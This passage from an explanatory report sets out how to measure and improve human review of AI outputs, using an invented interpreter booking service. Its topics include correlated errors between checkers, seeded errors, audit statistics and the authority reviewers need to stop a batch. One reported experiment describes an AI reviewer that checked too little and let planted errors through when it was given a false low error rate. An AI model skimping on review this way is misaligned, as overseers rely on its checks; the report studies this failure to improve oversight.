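The first term is the rate at which both checkers would miss an error if their misses were unrelated, and the second is the extra share they both miss because their misses tend to coincide.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Errors escaping, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| 0.75 | 24.8% | 7.4 |
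| 1 | 30% | 9 |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 65% of the errors the first one missed, although she misses only 30% of errors overall.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that five of the 30 errors don't show on the screen, so everyone misses them, and that each reviewer also misses four of the other 25. Even if their misses among those 25 are unrelated, both reviewers will miss the same five to six errors on average, nearly as many as with a correlation of 0.5. A third reader of the same screen would hardly help, but a person who phoned the clients could find all five of the errors that don't show on it.

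Reading all 800 flagged bookings a second time, at two minutes each, takes 27 hours a week. With a correlation of 0.5, the second reading catches about three more errors, which saves 10 hours on the earlier figures. Even with no correlation, it would save only 20. It also adds false alarms. If each reviewer stops 10% of the correct bookings and their false alarms are unrelated, two reviewers will stop 146 instead of 77. The service should therefore reserve second checks for bookings where an error would do far more harm than usual, such as those with a warning about a violent ex-husband.

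### Two people in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up. Of 144 students, 48 flew a simulated aircraft alone and the other 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

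On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people alone on either measure. If people alone missed 31% of the events and the members of a pair had watched independently, pairs would have missed only about 10%. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a gap that large, but it could have failed to detect a small benefit.

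However, the second person, the co-pilot, was supposed to watch the instruments while also working through multiplication problems. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. Skitka also mentions a parallel study in which two-person crews of pilots made the same kinds of mistake, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

Training worked better than adding a second person. Students who had learned about the two kinds of mistake and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction was less effective, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events. Even so, an hour's training on the mistakes people make with the booking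 system would cost much less than a second reviewer.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Each check takes 6.4 minutes, and the practice costs Britain's National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year, according to ISRCTN's *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (2026), the registration of a planned study. But *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

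Adding a second checker can fail to reduce errors, partly because the second check is rarely separate from the first. In an *independent* double check, each nurse compares the drug, dose and patient with the chart without hearing the other's answer. In a *primed* check, one nurse tells the other what to expect. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) describes a study in which Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required independent checks for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of those checks were independent, and 93% were primed. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting departures from procedure as well as wrong doses.

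When the rules let nurses choose whether to double-check a dose, double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100 and the others had 37. The nurses may have double-checked some kinds of dose more than others, so this doesn't prove that the second check helped. Still, a person who asks for a second opinion probably has a doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for.

Double checks do better in experiments with planted errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that nurses who double-checked caught more errors than nurses who checked alone, though many errors still went undetected. In a trial by Westbrook, 82 nurses prepared drugs in simulations, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent double check. Single checks caught 66% of the planted errors and double checks 78%.

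If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, two nurses who each missed 34% of errors would have missed only 11% together. They missed 22%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The effect of double checks also differed greatly with experience. Double checks raised the catch rate of experienced nurses from 63% to 83%. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% with a double check, but this drop was not statistically significant.

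Westbrook, who leads a campaign against mandatory double checks, describes the trial less favourably in her article. She reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This figure seems to refer to each nurse's performance as the first of two checkers, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors than nurses alone. Her evidence from ordinary practice is stronger. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months.

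### Leaving it to the other checker

People tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. In Westbrook's trial, the less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

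Reduced effort could explain much of the apparent correlation between the nurses' misses. If working in a pair lowered each nurse's catch rate from 66% to 60%, a correlation of only 0.25 would produce the trial's result. A manager would want to know whether checkers are trying less hard or tending to miss the same errors, because giving them different evidence reduces the overlap but doesn't make them try harder.

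At the booking service, a modest loss of effort would cancel most of the benefit of a second check. If each reviewer missed 40% of the errors instead of 30% because she relied on the other, and the correlation between their misses was 0.5, together they would miss 28%. One reviewer who knew that nobody would check after her would miss 30%.

Two reviewers can each check less because the other is there, even if neither is lazy. In Lijo's model of checking time, the best amount of time to spend falls when a missed error does less harm, and an error does less harm if a colleague will probably catch it. The mistake is that each reviewer counts on the other to be careful.

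The service could choose the bookings for a second check only after the first reviewer has decided, and hide her answer from the second reviewer. It could also record each person's misses separately, so that both remain accountable for their own work. The overlap between their separate answers also helps to estimate how many errors both missed. A form with two signatures would not be enough. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, points out that a double check recorded as complete may not have been independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and a busy booking office would have similar problems.

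### Asking a second model

A second AI model doesn't get tired or resent the extra work, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

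Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies. Using a competitor's model as the second checker may therefore help less as both models improve.

These percentages are not the correlation in the formula, because they leave out how often both models are wrong in the first place. Suppose that a second model reads each booking request and software compares its answer with the booking. A wrong booking then gets through only if the second model makes the same mistake:

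**share of errors that pass = share where the second model is also wrong × share of those with the same wrong answer**

If the second model is also wrong on half of the first model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 30% of the errors pass. If it instead picked at random among three wrong answers, 17% would pass. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly combines these two rates, by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong.

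Newer tests also find a lot of overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, including about nine in ten of the questions that the vote got wrong. A service would do better to send disagreements between models to a person than to accept the majority's answer, though with 15 models that person might have very many to review.

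*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Forecasting errors differ from missed booking errors because an unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong at once. But if two checkers' misses were as strongly correlated, the second would catch few of the errors the first missed.

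### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

An AI reviewer may also check too little. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short financial briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief gave nine figures from three companies' accounts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number from an earlier period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure in a brief took nine lookups.

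The instructions told the reviewer to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures in a brief was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) did. The reviewer missed no errors when the instructions gave the true rate. When they gave the rate as 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief on average and missed nine of the 12 errors, so 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review.

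Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so its ability to recognise errors was not the problem. But with the false error rate, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40 briefs, which was reasonable given that rate and the costs it had.

Adding a warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with errors. Someone setting up an AI reviewer would do better to leave out the error rate and require the reviewer to check every line. In a separate test with no stated rate, the reviewer checked every line of all 20 briefs.

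That thoroughness had no benefit in the separate test, because the drafts contained no errors. Drafting with the small model and then reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Lijo tested only one reviewer model, and all the errors it had a chance to catch were planted and detectable from the accounts.

### Alerts for a person to investigate

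A model can act as a critic, listing possible errors and leaving a person to check them and decide. Critics also invent some errors. The model that looked for omissions in Shin's scan reports raised a false alert on one in eight of the scans with no second hazard. At that rate, a critic would raise false alerts on about 96 of the 770 correct bookings on the flagged list. Even if it found all 30 errors, about three quarters of its alerts would be false.

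A critic can make an invented error sound as convincing as a real one, and a reviewer might change a correct booking in response. One safeguard would be to require the critic to quote the words in the request that contradict the booking. Software could then discard any alert whose quotation doesn't appear in the request. This would remove alerts based on made-up quotations, but the critic could still misread real ones.

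The absence of an alert can also mislead. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one regular AI user said they don't go through much of an AI agent's work unless it isn't working. A reviewer who sees "no problems found" at the top of a booking may likewise not look much further. In the programming experiment, people missed most of the errors in code that had passed its automatic checks, but the experiment had no comparison group without those checks, so the pass may not have been the cause.

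### The person first, the machine second

A service can reduce this risk by having the person decide first and having software prompt a second look only if its result differs. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied this approach at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme, with 119 radiologists. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so the AI added to an existing second check.

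The AI system marked a mammogram as normal when it was confident that it was. It also had a "safety net", which prompted a radiologist to look again if she had judged a mammogram normal but the system rated it as very suspicious. When the system wasn't confident either way, it offered no prediction. That fits the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that uncertain AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

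*Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a later review, reports that 463,094 women had mammograms between July 2021 and February 2023, 260,739 of them with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than those without it, or about one more per 1,000. They also called fewer women back for further tests, so they did not find the extra cancers simply by recalling more women.

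These figures don't show how much the safety net contributed, because the "normal" marks were in use at the same time. Those marks may have given radiologists more time for the harder cases, or made them less careful with the cases marked normal. The study was also a rollout in ordinary practice, not a randomised trial, so the women or radiologists in the two groups may have differed. A higher detection rate also doesn't measure how many cancers went undetected, and counting those takes years of follow-up.

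*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation, tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms, with records of what happened to the women over the next 39 months. The system detected 25% of the *interval cancers*, which are cancers that the original screening missed and that came to light before the next one. It missed 75% of these, compared with 46% of all the cancers counted, so its misses partly overlapped with people's. Some interval cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram at all, in which case no second reader could have found them.

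The British figure is for what the system detected by itself. A radiologist who has just judged a mammogram normal might dismiss the alert, so some of the 25% would still have been missed in practice. When the system ran at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care, its threshold needed adjusting because the new mammograms differed from those in the first test.

The booking service could try working in the same order. Suppose its reviewers approve about 700 of the 800 flagged bookings, including nine wrong ones. A second model then reads the original requests and marks 40 of the approved bookings for another look, five of them wrong. If the reviewers spend two minutes on each and correct four, the second look takes 80 minutes. Having another person read all 800 would take 27 hours and, with a correlation of 0.5, catch only three. For the most serious bookings, the alert should go to a colleague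 who hasn't seen the first decision, since the original reviewer may be inclined to defend it.

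## Measuring how many errors get past the review

The booking service can't tell whether a second look, or any other change to its review, is worthwhile until it knows how many errors its reviewers miss. Its ordinary records show only how many bookings the reviewers corrected.

### Why the number of corrections misleads

Suppose the reviewers correct 21 of the week's 800 flagged bookings, or 2.6%. Very different situations could produce that figure.

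| Wrong bookings among the 800 | Catch rate | Corrected | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100% | 21 | 0 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 | 9 |
| 105 | 20% | 21 | 84 |

Changes in the number of corrections over time are just as hard to interpret. If the number halves, the AI may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewers may be catching half as many.

The correction rate becomes useful beside a separate measurement of the AI's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI systems that write and test software, recommends this comparison. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors isn't reviewing, whatever the official procedure. If every correction is justified, then

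**catch rate = correction rate ÷ error rate before review**

Suppose someone checks a random sample of the flagged bookings against the source records before the reviewers see them, and finds 3.75% of them wrong. The catch rate is then 2.6 ÷ 3.75, or about 70%.

The formula overstates how many errors reviewers catch if they also change correct bookings. Someone who changed 30 of the 800 bookings at random would appear to have caught every error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. The booking service could check 30 corrections a month against the source records. It shouldn't set reviewers a target number of corrections, because the easiest way to meet one is to change bookings that were right.

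Complaints are no better as a measure. According to the same paper, people may not complain because they don't know how or fear it will count against them. A client who speaks little English may have both reasons.

### Threat images in airport screening

A manager can measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors, called *seeded errors*, among the real outputs. Airports have done this for years with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%. When a security officer flags an item as suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. It also records every projected item she misses.

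The share of projected images an officer catches is only useful if it reflects how well she would find a real weapon. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years, and compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

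Officers with higher scores on the projected images did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But officers found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean an officer would find 90% of real weapons. An earlier study found a moderate correlation between projected-image scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

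Some projected images are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. Of the 600, 34% either looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

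The effect on scores seems small, though. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a later experiment with 83 officers, found that items lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to detect. It estimated that without this flaw, officers at the airport would miss 12.8% of projected items instead of 11.7%.

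### Whether planted errors make people more alert

Seeding errors also makes them more common, which could counteract people's tendency to miss rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback on their answers. In one condition, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, with hardly any false alarms.

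When students had to look for both T and O, the planted displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more readily at items resembling that letter, but didn't inspect more of each display. If the booking service planted only wrong-language errors, its reviewers might get better at finding those but no better at noticing an ignored warning about a violent ex-husband.

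Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the students' belief that targets were more common, not to the feedback alone. That fits *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking faces against identity cards, which found no evidence that feedback helped them catch rare mismatches.

Counting the planted ones, a quarter of the displays the students saw contained a T. To make a quarter of the reviewers' bookings wrong, the service would have to add about 230 errors a week to its 800 flagged bookings, which would take almost eight hours to read at two minutes each. Adding 15 a week would raise the share of wrong bookings only from 3.75% to 5.5%, so the service should use seeding to measure its reviewers and not rely on it to make them more alert.

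### Seeding the booking queue

To make a seed, someone takes a past booking with confirmed details, gives it an invented client and changes one thing. For example, she replaces a Cantonese interpreter with a man whose profile says "Chinese". Software puts the seed in the queue, and it looks like any other booking. The calculation has two steps:

**catch rate = seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors shown**

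**real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate**

Suppose the service plants 15 errors a week for four weeks and the reviewers catch 42 of the 60, or 70%. With so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 57% to 80%. If the reviewers also caught 21 real errors in the last week, there were probably about 30 in total (21 ÷ 0.7), of which nine got past them. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70% gives totals of about 26 and 37 real errors. The uncertainty is a little larger than this range suggests, because reviewers who catch 70% on average won't catch exactly 70% every week.

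The estimate assumes that the seeds are as hard to find as the real errors. If the seeds were so easy that reviewers caught 90% of them, the service would conclude that only two real errors had escaped. Real mistakes from past complaints and audits make better seeds than invented ones, although they will under-represent the kinds of error that nobody has noticed.

Even when the seeded errors are realistic, the estimate depends on the mix of types. Suppose 30 of the 60 seeds are visible on the booking screen, and reviewers catch 27 of them (90%). The other 30 show only in the original request, and reviewers catch 15 (50%). If nine of the 21 real errors they caught were of the first kind and 12 of the second, the estimated total is 9 ÷ 0.9 + 12 ÷ 0.5 = 34 real errors. Using the overall catch rate of 70% gives 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30, which leaves out four of the errors estimated to have escaped.

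Seeds can also test for a wrong language on the request, which no reviewer can find by reading. The telephone number on such a seed should belong to a colleague who speaks Cantonese and plays the client. Similarly, airports still need covert tests because projected images test only how well officers read the X-ray. Buser and colleagues also warn that an officer who suspects a bag may wrongly relax after learning that the system hasn't added an image. The booking service could avoid this problem by waiting until the end of the day to tell reviewers which bookings were seeds.

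If a reviewer approves a seed and the software treats it as genuine, an interpreter may travel to an appointment that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the service should give each seed a mark that reviewers can't see, block every message and payment for marked bookings, and test the block before planting any seeds. It also has to keep seeds out of its statistics and any data that trains the AI. At airports, officers must examine the bag again without the projected image.

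Reviewers will learn to recognise seeds that stay in use for a long time. In Buser and colleagues' data, the average score rose over the four years, perhaps because officers had become more skilled or had seen the images before. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping the set of seeds secret and changing it regularly.

### Fairness to reviewers

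Many European airports take officers who score below a minimum off screening until they have had more training and passed a test. Some also reward or penalise officers for their scores. If seeding has consequences like these, the scores must separate good reviewers from unlucky ones. Buser and colleagues measured how well they do with

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of people's true scores}}{\text{variance of their measured scores}}$$

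A reliability of 0.7 is generally enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals require at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. On average, each officer had to be shown about 125 projected images for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. More images were needed in later years, when most scores were so high that they hardly differed.

Four reviewers who share 15 seeds a week would each need more than a year to see 214. After four weeks, each has seen only 15. Even if all four are equally good and catch 70% of errors, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them catches eight or fewer of their 15. A manager who sent that person for training would be reacting to chance rather than to a difference in skill.

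Reviewers should know that seeds exist and what the service will do with the results. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are and comparing this with their accuracy, which can be measured on seeds because the service has the right answers.

### Auditing the bookings that nobody reviewed

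Seeds measure what reviewers do with the bookings they see, but 9,000 bookings a week go through without review. To estimate the errors in those, the service needs an *audit*, in which someone checks a random sample against the source records. The service can use the 200 random checks it already makes each week as part of its routing.

Suppose that ten weeks of checks cover 2,000 bookings and find four errors. The estimated error rate is 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2%. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, presents the standard "exact" interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If *X* is the number of errors in a sample of 2,000, the limits are the rates that satisfy

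$$P(X \ge 4 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad P(X \le 4 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

The limits for the error rate are about 0.05% and 0.51%. Finding four or more errors would be surprising if the true rate were at the lower limit, as would finding four or fewer if it were at the upper limit. The 9,000 unseen bookings contain about 18 errors a week, but the number could be anywhere from five to 46.

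The upper limit is just below the break-even rate of 0.53%, so the service can justify not reviewing these bookings. The margin is narrow, since a fifth error would have raised the limit to 0.58%.

Auditors also miss errors. An auditor who finds 80% of errors will report four when there are five. To measure an auditor's catch rate, the service can add a few seeded errors to the audit sample. Lijo recommends that auditors work blind once the original work is finished. At the booking service, this means hiding from auditors the AI's confidence score and whether a colleague approved the booking.

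The service should also audit a sample of the flagged bookings that reviewers approved. If they approve about 700 a week and nine of those are wrong, an audit of 400 would find about five errors. Unlike the seeds, these are errors the AI actually made. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing how often a checker misses planted flaws with how often it misses the AI's own. If reviewers miss 30% of the seeds but 45% of the real errors, the seeds are too easy. The paper reports no experiments, so the usual size of this gap is unknown.

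### Dropping the review after clean audits

If an audit finds no errors, the estimated error rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. At an error rate of *p*, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the audit leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in 3/*n* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon whose first 100 operations had no complications can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3%. *single event*, a statistical note on a University of York website, uses 2.5% instead of 5%, which gives a more cautious limit of about 3.7/*n*.

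| Clean audits in a row | Error rate is probably below | Errors a week this allows among 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 270 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 45 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The number of clean audits a service needs before it drops a review depends on the harm an error does. In Lijo's example, errors in an AI draft take five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, but ten hours to fix if they get past the review. Reviewing then stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and a service would have to audit 352 drafts without finding an error to establish that the rate is that low.

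The most serious bookings would need more audits than the service can realistically do. If overlooking a warning about a violent ex-husband is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, and finding the error takes one minute, the break-even rate is about 0.01%. Showing that errors are rarer than that requires 30,000 audits that find none. At 50 such bookings a week, this would take more than 11 years, so the service should keep reviewing all of them.

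Earlier audits still count after a single error. With one error in *n* audits, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a service that needed 600 clean audits would need about 950 in total. But the service should fix the sample size in advance, because extending the audit after each disappointing result gives a bad system several chances to pass, and the service can no longer claim 95% confidence. It also can't use audits of an old model to certify a new one.

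### Overlap between two reviewers

A service can also estimate the total number of errors by having two reviewers check the same outputs separately. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 800 flagged bookings without seeing the other's answers. After confirming the errors against the source records, the service finds that each reviewer caught 21, of which 15 were the same. The first reviewer found 15 of the 21 errors that the second found, so her catch rate is about 71%. Dividing her 21 errors by that rate gives the total:

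$$\text{total errors} \approx \frac{\text{found by A} \times \text{found by B}}{\text{found by both}} = \frac{21 \times 21}{15} \approx 29$$

Together they found 27 different errors, so both missed about two others. The calculation works without planting errors or knowing the error rate in advance. But both must find enough of the same errors, because with only two or three in common, one more or fewer would greatly change the result.

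The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, but checkers often miss the same errors. Suppose there are 30 errors and each reviewer misses nine, including six that both miss. Each finds 21 errors, 18 of which the other also finds, so the formula estimates a total of 21 × 21 ÷ 18, or 24.5. Since the reviewers found 24 errors between them, the service would conclude that almost none had escaped, when six had. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on languages and the other on the notes, because they will find few of the same errors.

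The estimate is sound as long as one of the two checks is equally likely to find every error. The best second check is therefore a random audit that includes a call to the client. If the auditor finds ten errors in a random sample of the flagged bookings and the reviewers had caught seven of them, the reviewers' catch rate is about 70%, even if they all tend to miss the same kinds of error. This method is more trustworthy than seeding but takes much longer. Finding 60 real errors would require auditing about 1,600 flagged bookings, which is 133 hours at five minutes each, whereas making 60 seeded errors might take five hours.

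### A measurement plan

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. In *Human review*, a page of its guidance on AI, the ICO asks organisations to document their sample sizes, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance, and to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI and why.

| Measurement | Sample | When to read the result | Change something if |
|---|---|---|---|
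| Corrections | Log all, check 30 a month | Monthly | 3 or more made a correct booking wrong |
| Seeded errors | 15 a week | Every 4 weeks | Reviewers catch 35 or fewer of 60 |
| Audit of unreviewed bookings | 200 a week | Weekly and every 10 weeks | 3 or more errors in a week, or 10 or more in 2,000 |
| Audit of approved bookings | 50 a week | Every 8 weeks | 10 or more errors in 400 |
| Overlap of two reviewers | One week's 800 flagged bookings | Twice a year | Either finds less than half of the other's errors |
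| Test requests from colleagues posing as clients | 10 a month, in different languages | Monthly | Any gets the wrong interpreter |

The limits allow for chance. Reviewers who still catch 70% of errors on average would catch 35 or fewer out of 60 about once every two years, while reviewers who had dropped to 50% would do so in about nine measurements out of ten.

The service should sort every result by the six kinds of error on its original list. With 15 seeds a week, it will have only ten of each kind after four weeks, too few to judge. After a year it will have about 130 of each, enough to measure each catch rate to within about eight percentage points. If a reviewer misses a seeded warning about a dangerous person, the miss deserves attention the first time it happens.

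For each error that gets past review, the service should also record how serious it was and how long it went unnoticed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI in their own research record both, along with the kind of human review each output received. A simple tally would count Washington's accented phone line as one error, although it lasted almost seven months.

The plan takes about 25 hours a week, nearly as long as the 27 hours of review it measures. Auditing the unreviewed bookings takes two thirds of that time. The service could halve the audit sample if it could accept taking twice as long to notice a change. The overlap test is the easiest part to drop, because shared blind spots make its results look reassuring when the review is at its worst.

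Comparing the number of corrections with the share of seeded errors caught can show where a problem lies. If corrections halve and reviewers still catch 70% of the seeded errors, the AI has probably improved. If corrections halve but reviewers now catch only 35%, the AI is making as many errors as before and the reviewers are missing more of them.

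## Giving reviewers authority and correcting the errors they find

Reviewers may start missing more errors for reasons they don't control, so retraining them may not help. A reviewer needs enough time for each item, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, access to the source record and the power to stop a batch. Someone also has to act on what the reviewer finds, because correcting one client's booking doesn't fix the same fault in other clients' bookings.

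### Time for each item

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on any review as

$$V \times L \le C$$

If properly reviewing every output that needs it would take more time than reviewers have, they must skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

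*L* includes the time spent responding to errors, which is easy to leave out of a budget. Reviewing the invented booking service's 800 flagged bookings at two minutes each takes 27 hours a week. If reviewers catch 26 errors and raise 77 false alarms, and each takes ten minutes to deal with, that adds 17 hours. If the manager pays for only 27 hours in total and the number of false alarms stays the same, reviewers will have about 50 seconds to read each booking. By the earlier formula for checking time, their catch rate would fall from 86% to 56%.

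Hiring helps for a limited time if the work keeps growing. If the workload grows by a share *g* each year, and the service has *s* times the staff it needs now, it runs out of capacity after

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 30% growth, having twice the necessary staff lasts 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes a cap on the work that enters review, measured by features that software can count, such as pages and claims in a patent application. The booking service could similarly limit how many bookings its AI makes each day and have staff make the rest by hand.

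Naito's model is theoretical, uses assumed growth rates, and is meant for institutions where anyone can submit work. A service whose bookings grow only as fast as hospital appointments might be able to keep up by hiring.

Software companies may already be past their limit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to add, but the trend is what Naito's inequality would predict.

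### Knowledge and the power to stop

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis. Somebody on the team would have to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves. If nobody did, the team would have to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything.

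This is a proposal, and a reviewer who understands a piece of work may still miss its errors. Even the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left 43% of the silent errors in place. But the booking service could easily try the idea by asking a reviewer once a month how she knows that the language on an approved booking is right. If she answers that it matches the form, she probably has no way to reach the client.

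Knowledge and authority may not be enough if the reviewer sees the AI's answer first. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) describes a pilot in which half a dozen civil judges use software called Learned Hand to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings. Court officials point out that judges must review and edit each draft before adopting it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects that a draft greatly influences a judge who hasn't yet taken a position, even when a human clerk wrote it. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice did more harm when it came first, which supports his objection. A judge could form a provisional view before opening the draft, though that would use up some of the time the software is meant to save.

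The power to stop a batch matters most when one cause produces many errors. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the system has misread a rule in 60 bookings. Holding and checking them takes five minutes each, while a failed appointment wastes 190 minutes more than an error caught in time. Holding the batch is worthwhile if the share of wrong bookings is likely to be above

$$\frac{5}{190} \approx 2.6\%$$

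or about one in 38. A reviewer who has confirmed one such error has good reason to expect more than that. She should be able to stop the batch herself, without asking a manager whose own target is bookings per day, and nobody should penalise her if the other 59 turn out to be correct. For an appointment in an hour's time, though, a delay could do as much harm as the wrong interpreter, so someone should phone the client straight away.

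### From one error to the others

Suppose the reviewer finds a Cantonese-speaking client booked with a man whose profile lists only "Chinese". She holds that booking and corrects it. She then searches for other booking errors with the same cause, which may look quite different from the first.

| Error found | Where to look for others |
|---|---|
| "Chinese" taken to include Cantonese | Cantonese bookings where the interpreter has no Cantonese certificate |
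| Client's language wrong on the request | The client's other bookings, and requests from the same receptionist |
| Interpreter's calendar out of date | All bookings since the interpreter last confirmed it |
| Another client's record used | Clients who share a name |
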